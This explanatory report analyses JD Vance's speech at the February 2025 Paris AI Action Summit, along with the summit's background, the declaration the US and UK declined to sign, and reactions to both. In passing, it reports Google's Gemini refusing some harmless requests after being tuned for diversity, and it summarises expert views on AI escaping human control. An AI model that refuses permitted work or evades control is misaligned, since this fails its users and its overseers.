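# JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

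## What was the Paris summit, and where did AI policy stand in February 2025?

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, Vice President of the United States, addressed the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society at the Grand Palais in Paris. He had been in office for three weeks. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, called the address his first major policy speech as vice president. He said that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry, criticised European rules for American technology companies, and warned against buying technology from authoritarian states. The same day, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's closing statement, the Paris declaration. By then the summit's hosts had turned away from AI safety, and the United States had scrapped its AI policy and not yet written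 a new one.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The Paris summit was the third in a series that the British government began at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The first meeting was about AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Delegates focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The meeting also gave rise to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's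 first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies made voluntary commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds for severe risk by the Paris summit, meaning the point at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without added safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the examples of helping someone make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. China attended but is not listed among the signatories. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating how it measures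 the risks of its frontier models and which risks it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below their thresholds.

France then expanded the summit and replaced "safety" in its name with "action", which in practice meant adoption and investment. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* listed five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. To attract investors, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and promoted the country's nuclear electricity with the phrase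 "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's oil slogan.

His co-chair, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, had a somewhat different emphasis. Speaking moments before Vance, in the address published as narendramodi.in's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, Modi said he wanted AI to benefit everyone and asked for a collective global effort on governance and standards that would "address risks, and build trust". The hosts still supported rules, but they had moved the Bletchley agenda of extreme risks from frontier models off the main stage. Transformer's *Leaked*, a report from an AI policy newsletter, recorded that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations presented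 emerging security threats and company safety frameworks at events they had hastily arranged in hotels around the city. He was disappointed, which may colour his account, but CSIS also reports that safety was nearly absent from the official documents and actively discussed at the side events. The organisers had already sidelined AI safety when Vance told the hall that he had not come to talk about it.

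### Three European laws

Vance's complaints about Europe concern three EU laws, which do quite different things.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. It leaves most other software alone or subjects it to light transparency rules. General-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models with "systemic risk"; the law presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Very little of this applied when Vance spoke. The bans had begun to apply nine days earlier, on 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models were due that August, and most of the high-risk rules in August 2026. The EU later reconsidered this timetable.

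The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms, not AI models as such. Platforms must act on notices of illegal content and explain their moderation decisions to users. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, most of which are run by American companies, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate. The EU's dispute with Washington is largely about this duty, because a platform may respond to it by limiting posts that are false but lawful. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

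The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is a privacy law. A company may process personal data only on one of several legal grounds, and people can demand to see, correct or delete the data it holds about them. The regulation applies to firms anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It affects AI because developers train models on huge collections of text that contain personal data. Vance objected more generally to the cost of compliance for small firms.

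### Washington between two policies

Until three weeks before the summit, American policy had been closer to the position taken at Bletchley. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley meeting, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Its best-known provision required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European figure. Around the same time, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to test frontier models and research how to test them.

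Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The date is often misreported. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's client alert, attributes the revocation to Trump's own AI order of 23 January. That order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", directed officials to review every measure taken under Biden's, to suspend or rescind those that stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The plan did not appear until July, so when Vance spoke in February he could describe the administration's direction but had no programme to present.

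The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and it came close to the best American systems of the time. It was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, fell 17%, after rising more than tenfold in about two years (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Investors had expected leading models to need ever more of Nvidia's chips, but DeepSeek had apparently managed with far less money. The news also gave Europeans brief hope that they too could compete, according to Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, a research body, whose comment appears in a *Financial Times* article reposted by Unique Tokens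 as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.

The claim in several accounts that the administration kept its own safety experts at home comes from Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), published four days before the speech. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed on the record that Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior adviser on AI, would travel in Vance's delegation. Two unnamed people close to the planning, and a third who had been briefed, told Reuters that no technical staff from the AI Safety Institute would attend. The two close to the planning added that the administration had cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments. The institute did not comment. The report is credible and specific, but it describes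 travel plans, not attendance, and gives no motive. Because the cancellations covered two departments, they do not by themselves prove that the White House singled out the institute. The absence was still conspicuous because the United States then chaired the international network of AI safety institutes.

### The declaration and the two refusals

The Paris declaration, in full the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", runs to fewer than a thousand words and binds nobody. Its signatories affirm six priorities:

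- wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good outcomes for workers
- environmental sustainability
- international coordination on governance

The statement's concrete measures are modest. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, and the signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and endorsed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The statement's single short paragraph on safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The statement omits the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had promised to bring to Paris.

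None of this was a surprise. The newsletter Transformer had published a draft dated 30 January that matches the signed version almost word for word. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new US administration's interest, and that Britain should then consider declining too. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments had already approved the statement in a written vote that closed on 6 February, so there was probably little room to change it in the final days.

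Counts of the signatories differ. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, 60 in all. CSIS gives 61 countries and blocs, while Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives 63, of which 61 are countries. Late additions may explain the differences, since the French presidency said on the day that more countries might join. The Canadian list includes China, India, Japan and every EU member state. Six of the 28 countries from Bletchley are missing from it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several Bletchley countries besides the United States and the United Kingdom "refused to sign", though some governments could also be missing because they were absent or undecided.

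In a statement quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated this almost verbatim in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington and, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, said it was unaware of the American position. Britain did join the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and back a statement on cybersecurity, so the environmental theme itself is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

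Britain's official complaint was that the summit statement did too little, but anonymous British sources suggest that the government also thought it went too far. One person close to the government told the *Financial Times* that the wording was "too restrictive", and a government source quoted by PYMNTS, a business news site, mentioned specific language that Britain had been unable to amend. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he found it hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with.

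The United States did not publicly explain at the time why it didn't sign. The closest thing to an official reason came from an anonymous White House official, who told NPR's Shivaram that it would be "inappropriate" to sign before Trump's action plan existed (*Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). The timing is consistent with this reason, but it explains only a delay in signing and doesn't identify an objection to anything in the text.

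Other explanations come from outside the administration. An official from a signatory country who attended the negotiations told the *Financial Times* that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites a Politico report that they objected to the calls for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. Both explanations are plausible, and both match what observers would have expected of the new administration.

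Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats a claim from *The Times* of London that the US had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published statement cites UN General Assembly resolutions and has a passage on AI and the environment, so if the US did set those conditions, the hosts did not meet two of them. The statement does not mention existential risk, but neither did the January draft, and Bouverot's dismissal of the subject suggests that the French needed little persuading to leave it out.

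## What did Vance say, and how does his argument run?

Vance spoke for about fifteen and a half minutes. His speech runs to 2,364 words in Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that AI could bring about a new industrial revolution, that too much regulation would prevent it, and that governments should therefore put their effort into building AI instead of restraining it. Press reports reworded or shortened several of his best-known lines, sometimes enough to change his argument.

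### The opening and the four points

After joking that he had come to Paris for the company and the free wine, Vance said he would talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", which he described as the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, meaning the Bletchley summit. The Journal's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), an Associated Press analysis, says he criticized the Biden administration for its caution and mocked a speech that Kamala Harris gave at the time. Vance named neither of them. He complained that at such conferences "our response is to be too self-conscious, too risk averse", and "our" seems to include everyone in the hall. Listeners could reasonably infer a criticism of Biden from this.

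He then announced four points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States the partner of choice for other countries and for businesses.
- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free from ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.
- The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it creates jobs in the United States.

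The rest of the speech follows this list only loosely. The passages on energy and on incumbents (companies already strong in the market) don't belong to any one of the four points.

Vance said that the United States had every component of the "full AI stack", the layers of technology from chips up to applications. He listed semiconductor design, frontier algorithms and applications, but not manufacturing. Although Taiwan then made most of the world's advanced AI chips, he promised that the most powerful systems would run on chips both designed and manufactured in America. He also said that the United States did not want to "go it alone", but that partnership would require international rules that foster AI, and that Europeans in particular should view AI with more optimism.

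Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, finds no real specifics in this offer. He suspects Vance was also addressing American technology and energy companies, which would gain if Europe relaxed its rules and bought more from them. That may be so, but parts of the speech make sense only as a message to foreign governments.

### Regulation and Europe

Vance credited the American lead to "an open regulatory environment". He cited a forecast, without saying whose, that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, with over half probably going to the United States. He said his administration's laws would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field, and invited other countries to follow this model if it suited them. Responding to reports that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, he said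 that America "cannot and will not accept that".

Vance gave two examples of burdensome rules. He said the Digital Services Act had created massive regulations about taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He accepted that the internet should be safe, but distinguished between stopping a predator from reaching a child and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also said the GDPR burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs and the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked users in the EU.

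Neither of these is an AI law, and Vance never mentioned the EU AI Act. Several reports wrongly give the impression that he criticised particular AI rules. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) says he called the AI Act onerous. *Vance tells Europeans that heavy regulation could kill AI* (VOA, 2025), a Reuters report, begins with Europe's "massive" regulations on artificial intelligence, but later correctly applies the word to the Digital Services Act. Vance would have needed a further argument to extend his two examples to AI.

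Vance's words for what regulation could do to AI were "kill", "paralyzing" and "strangles". "Cripple" is also often attributed to him, and it appears in Adamson and Madhani's Associated Press report and in Fox Business' *Vance tells world leaders AI must be 'free from ideological bias'*. Quoting him as saying "cripple" is inaccurate, but it doesn't distort his meaning, since his own words are at least as strong.

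### Power plants and "hand-wringing"

Vance then moved from regulation to energy. He said the AI industry needed reliable electricity and good chips, yet too many friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. In his most famous line, he said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, "from reliable power plants to the manufacturing facilities" that could make the chips of the future.

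Most people have seen only half of this sentence. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* introduces the speech with the words about hand-wringing, and The Journal ends the quotation at "building". The full passage is about physical construction. Vance then said that AI depends on people who work with their hands as well as those who write code, and that the AI economy would mainly transform "the world of atoms".

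In context, the line is more specific but hardly less dismissive of safety work. A government can approve power plants and test AI models at the same time. Vance set the two against each other without giving any reason to think that one delays the other.

Vance then compared AI to the industrial revolution. He said it offered a change on the scale of the steam engine or Bessemer steel (made by the first cheap process for producing steel in bulk), but that this change would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from "taking the risks necessary to advance the ball".

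### Incumbents and image generators

Vance said this also would not happen if "massive players" came to dominate AI and used it to censor people or control their thoughts. He said those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often companies with an incumbent's advantage. When such a company requests safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a warning about regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the companies they regulate.

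*The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, a hostile commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (Wildeford, 2025) both dispute Vance's facts, replying that the biggest technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. There is also a tension within the speech, because the companies most likely to keep American AI on top are themselves massive incumbents. Vance had criticized these companies before. *The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, notes that he once called for breaking up Google and admired Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who was known for her aggressive stance against anti-competitive practices. It doubts that the administration would act on such views, and Mannes points out that doing so would be a form of regulation.

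Vance then said that governments, businesses and non-profit organisations had used AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". He cited image generators that showed George Washington as Black and America's doughboys, its First World War infantry, as women. The Washington example comes from Google's Gemini. In February 2024 a post on X showed Gemini's response to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father: a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson helped spread the images, and Google then blocked Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), a Washington Post report in the Anchorage Daily News.

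Vance's reference to the doughboys is harder to trace. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* (2024) describes widely shared pictures of soldiers, but they showed German soldiers from 1943, whom Gemini had drawn as Black, Asian and Indigenous. Vance may have had another picture in mind, or he may have misremembered.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, said in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range is plainly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He did not describe how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possibilities to the Washington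 Post. Google might have been adding words to users' requests without showing them, so that a request for a chef became one for an Indigenous chef. Or it might have generated more pictures than it displayed and moved those with darker-skinned people to the front. Either method would have been a fix to a finished model, and Mitchell thought Google should have chosen better training data in the first place.

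Companies make such adjustments because image models also err in the other direction. In his address that morning, published by PMIndia, Modi had said that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand will probably draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed people dominate the training data. Gemini seems to have had both faults at once. Shortly before Google blocked the feature, a Washington Post reporter asked it for an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, among others, and got images of white people. Removing a company's adjustments would therefore leave a model with whatever slant its data already had, rather than make it neutral.

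The episode is also an awkward example for an argument against regulation. A private company made the mistake, no law had required it, and the company withdrew the feature about three weeks after launch, under public ridicule. Yet Vance responded to it by promising that the administration would "ensure" that American AI systems are free from ideological bias and never restrict free speech. Mannes asks whether a developer would then be free to sell a chatbot that answers from Marxist philosophy. Vance didn't address this conflict, in which the government cannot guarantee that American AI is unbiased if it allows the chatbot, and restricts what people may publish if it doesn't.

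### Authoritarian regimes and workers

After discussing bias, Vance turned to foreign censorship. He said that hostile adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, watch their users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence and spread propaganda. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and would close the routes by which adversaries could obtain dangerous capabilities. In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, noted that Vance listed AI technologies separately from chips. Brundage took "AI technologies" to mean trained models and the secrets behind them, whose security he thought governments had long neglected.

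Vance then warned the audience about cheap technology that authoritarian regimes subsidise and export, "from CCTV to 5G equipment". He said that partnering with such regimes meant chaining one's nation to "an authoritarian master". He told the audience that if a deal looked too good to be true, they should remember that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product".

He named neither China nor DeepSeek. Reuters wrote only that he "appeared to take aim at China". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, is less careful and links his promise about American chips to an "AI race against China". Few in the hall can have doubted that he meant China, since it is the best-known exporter of both products. The Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, was in the audience, according to London Business School's *Deconstructing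 JD Vance’s speech on AI* (2025).

Vance was most absolute about workers. Early in the speech he said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that AI industry leaders who worry about this miss the point. He presented this as agreement with Modi, whose talk he had sat through (Sanger, 2025, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*). But Modi had claimed less. He called job losses AI's "most feared disruption", said that technology had historically changed the nature of work without abolishing it, and concluded that people would need retraining.

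When Vance returned to the subject near the end, he too was more guarded. He said the administration refused to see AI as a "purely disruptive technology" that would "inevitably" automate jobs away, and that "the most immediate applications" almost all supplemented workers. That claim covers only immediate applications, so it can't support the word "never". He expected wages to rise and companies to bring offshored work back to a labour force trained in AI, with help from a "worker first approach to immigration". He also said schools would teach students to manage AI tools and workers would have a say in all major federal policy decisions.

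Wildeford asked what the plan was for keeping humans from being replaced. Brundage, who had helped build a team working on AI's economic effects, answered that there was none at the time. He also noted that Vance had sided with economic populists against the technology right on this point.

### Lafayette's sword

Vance closed by describing his visit the day before to Les Invalides, the military museum in Paris, where his guide let him hold the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said it made him think of the civilisation that France and America had built with such weapons, which are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands. AI, he said, was another thing that "could be conceived of as dangerous". He argued that if governments chose to hold themselves back, they would alter not only GDP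 or the stock market but also the future of the project that Lafayette and the American Founders began.

When Vance compared AI with a weapon, he acknowledged its danger more than anywhere else in the speech, but he attributed that danger entirely to whoever holds it. If he is right, governments should care much more about who gets AI than about how developers build it. His policies fit this view, since he wanted to keep chips and models away from adversaries and leave developers in friendly countries largely alone.

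Vance never said outright whose hands are the right ones, but the speech suggests they are American first, followed by those of allies who accept American terms. The sword belongs to a history shared by France and the United States, and he had already said that the most powerful AI systems would be built in America. The wrong hands are those of authoritarian governments and, apparently, of large companies that would use AI to control what people think. Vance did not say who would judge whether an American company or the American government was misusing AI.

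The comparison also assumes that AI, like a sword, does nothing until someone picks it up. Mowshowitz objects that Vance considers only one way a machine more capable than humans could go wrong, which is that the wrong people get it first. The Christian Post's *Historian warns AI will take over religion law* reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar comparison at Davos in 2026. He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". Harari's objection gets stronger as AI systems do more without supervision. Even a passive tool can cause accidents when its user has good intentions. Only one person can wield a sword at a time, but anyone could already download DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, and Vance did not discuss this difference.

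### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, Vance's reasoning comes to this:

1. AI could bring about a new industrial revolution.
2. It will do so only if innovators are free to take risks.
3. Excessive regulation deters them from taking risks.
4. Those who ask for safety rules often stand to gain from them, so governments should treat such requests with suspicion.
5. If America and its allies hold back, they endanger their prosperity and the project of the American Founders.

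Governments should therefore put opportunity ahead of restraint.

Vance supported his claim that AI will bring an industrial revolution by comparing it to steam and steel and by listing fields where it will be applied, such as health care and national security. He named nothing that AI had already achieved. Mannes, who doubted that AI would be so transformative, would have given specific examples with tangible benefits, but Wildeford thinks the comparison understates what AI will do. Even if the premise is true, it does not clearly support Vance's conclusion, because a technology powerful enough to remake the economy could also do a great deal of damage.

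Vance relied on the American record to link freedom and innovation. He reasoned that because the United States regulated lightly and leads in AI, light regulation must have produced the lead. Mannes instead credits basic research and higher education, and considers the administration hostile to both. Vance's European examples are more direct evidence that rules have drawbacks, but he didn't say how much compliance costs or how many firms had blocked European users.

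Vance's argument depends heavily on the word "excessive". Nobody favours excessive regulation, and he never said where excess begins. At times he dropped the qualifier, as when he said near the start that "to restrict its development now" would paralyse the technology, which seems to rule out even light limits. His examples support at most the milder claim that badly designed rules can burden small firms.

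Vance's point about incumbents is a reply to people who would object that the leading developers themselves warn of serious dangers. It suggests that these warnings are self-serving, but it cannot show that regulation is harmful. A company may profit from a rule that is also good for the public, and Vance's wording allows for this, since he only said that governments "ought to ask" who benefits. Many of the warnings also come from outside the industry. Brundage, who says he left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, cites the International AI Safety Report as credible and well protected from industry influence.

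Vance asserted the danger to the American project in a single sentence and did not explain it. Presumably he meant that authoritarian states would take the lead if democracies slowed down, as his earlier passage about adversaries suggests.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires that holding back would do more harm than the rules would prevent. Vance never compared the two, though his admirers might say he did not have to. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praises him for rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle, which allows governments to restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. The institute prefers "permissionless innovation", where developers go ahead unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. This works well enough when early failures are small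 and people can learn from them. Those who worry about catastrophic risks deny that AI's early failures will always be like this, and Vance did not answer that objection.

### The risks he left out

Vance acknowledged some harms, all of them deliberate: online child predators, surveillance, propaganda, censorship and the theft of technology. He did not mention accidents, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. Wildeford notes that the International AI Safety Report had found scientific evidence of emerging risks in the last three of these areas. Modi, by contrast, had just called for action on cybersecurity and deepfakes. He had also mentioned the fear that machines will surpass human intelligence, though only to reassure his audience that humans still control their future.

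Just after the sword story, Vance added a qualification that many accounts omit. He said his emphasis on opportunity did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Mowshowitz did not discuss this sentence and concluded that Vance opposed taking any precautions, which is more than the text supports.

Brundage thought the sentence acknowledged the problem more strongly than the leaked draft of the summit declaration did. He also considered it plausible that Vance would accept very light safety rules if they targeted the most extreme risks and big companies did not control them. He admitted that this took some reading between the lines, since he inferred it from Vance playing down other risks but not the most extreme ones. But Vance would also have said nothing about extreme risks if he had never thought about them.

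## How did industry and AI safety researchers respond?

Supporters of the speech praised Vance. The best-known critics, including Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mainly criticised the summit. Most of their complaints would have applied even if Vance had not attended, because the French hosts had already made safety less prominent. A smaller group of researchers and commentators challenged Vance's argument.

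### Praise from business and free-market groups

The R Street Institute praised the speech the same day and saw it as completing a one-month correction of American AI policy. It called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and said that "anti-innovation interest groups" had used the earlier summits to try to slow or pause AI. The institute considered Vance's offer of partnership to Europe the most important passage. It argued that if Europe burdened Western technology companies with rules, autocratic governments would fill the gap. It conceded that some leaders might find Vance arrogant but thought they needed to hear him.

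The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, responded on 3 March. Richards (2025), a policy director there, called the turn from safety to opportunity a "much-needed paradigm shift". He also welcomed Vance's warning about regulation and his forecast of higher wages, and said AI was already helping smaller companies sell more and hire more people. Richards then used the speech to ask Congress for a single national strategy, which Vance had not raised, warning that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were moving towards "EU-style AI regulation". The Chamber accepted some new rules, provided they were based on risk and relied mainly on existing law.

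According to Mowshowitz, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI, called the speech "brilliant", and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, also endorsed it. Both men worked for the White House by then, so their approval is weak evidence of what investors in general thought. Start-ups had reason to like Vance's promise of a level playing field for "little tech". Mowshowitz suspected that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, was behind the administration's talking points, but he offered no evidence.

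Some company heads had made a similar case before Vance spoke. On Monday 10 February Sundar Pichai of Google told the summit that the biggest risk "could be missing out", and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral said that Europe and the world needed to adopt AI faster. Both remarks appear in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came closest to Vance on European rules. When Sky News asked him about regulation, he said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", Adamson and Madhani report. He also said they could decide whatever they wanted and would have to balance AI's potential against its risks. He did not ask Europe to repeal any rules. Altman told Axios that the summit had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul. He described people there as excited about AI and hopeful that "maybe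 we can figure out how to make this technology safe", a link between enthusiasm and safety that Vance had not made.

### The critics and their targets

Amodei thanked the French government for bringing companies, researchers and policymakers together, but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI and the economic upheaval he thought was coming fast. Vance would have agreed about the democratic lead, but they differed on the other two subjects, since Vance had left out the gravest risks and said that AI would never replace human beings. Eight months later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) strongly agreed with more recent comments by Vance about maximising the uses of AI that help people, such as medical breakthroughs.

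Bengio wrote on X that AI posed major risks, and that they were near enough that world leaders should take them "much more seriously". He said the summit had missed this opportunity. He acknowledged important discussions about health and the environment, but thought their promise depended on dealing realistically with the risks of frontier models.

Before the summit opened, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said in an interview that AI systems must come with cast-iron guarantees against mass harm to humans (Fichou 2025, *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*). After the summit he told the *Financial Times*: "You cannot have innovation without safety." Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, said that Paris had "guillotined" the process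 begun at Bletchley. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy 2025) includes both quotations and presents them as protests against the summit's neglect of existential risk, not as replies to Vance.

Tegmark's institute had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Some safety advocates thus opposed the declaration, as Washington did, but for opposite reasons. Daniel Eth, an AI researcher whose posts Mowshowitz quotes, said he was proud of the United States and Britain for refusing to sign, because the text had sidelined loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

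Many commentators called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but they meant different things. Amodei and Bengio meant that leaders had neglected serious dangers. Three scholars at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI used the phrase while welcoming the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, applied it to the American and British refusals to sign the summit declaration, because he thought signing would have helped marginalise speculative risks permanently.

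Civil society groups were also divided, and many had concerns other than catastrophe. Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, prepared remarks for the Monday that read almost like a rebuttal of Vance's speech the next day. According to Axios, she warned that even modest projections had AI displacing many millions of workers within five years. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, was more content, and thought "the right conversations are happening". Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, were pleased that the sustainability of AI itself had become a lasting subject of international politics. The scholar Kate Crawford saw a "rupture" between those who wanted expansion without guard rails and a public-interest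 camp that wanted labour protection, safety and oversight.

Critics of the speech itself were mostly independent writers and researchers. Mowshowitz was the harshest. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, objected to the government's approach even though he generally favors developing technology quickly. He wanted governments to press ahead with fusion, gene editing and space travel, because "most technologies fail in survivable ways". He made an exception for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because he did not expect anyone to get a second try.

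### The evidence before the delegates

Delegates could check what Vance had left out by consulting a recent scientific survey, the first full International AI Safety Report. Bengio presented it at the École normale supérieure in Paris on the Thursday before the summit and said that proof of further risks, "like biological attacks or cyberattacks", was steadily appearing (AFP, via The Sun Malaysia). Like other work on extreme risks, the report had little place on the official programme.

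Ninety-six experts produced the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The American nominee, Saif Khan, came from the Commerce Department. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, so the US took part under Biden. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent any government's views.

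The experts treated some harms as already well established. These include scams, sexual images made without consent, biased or unreliable answers, and violations of privacy. Developers had ways to reduce such problems, but no combination of them fully solved any. For more severe risks, the evidence was newer and more mixed:

- **Biological weapons.** In tests of planning how to produce such weapons, an AI system sometimes outperformed human experts who had internet access. One company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Actually making a weapon still took substantial resources and expertise, and governments keep much of the relevant research classified.
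- **Cyberattacks.** Researchers had built systems that could find and exploit some software vulnerabilities on their own. With human help, AI had also found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The experts did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more.
- **Loss of control.** There was broad consensus that existing AI could not escape human control in a lasting way. Opinions about the next several years ranged from implausible to likely, and some experts considered it a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be so great.

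After the writing had ended, OpenAI announced early results for a model called o3, and Bengio added a note about them. The model did far better than earlier ones on hard tests of programming and reasoning, and made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed its risks.

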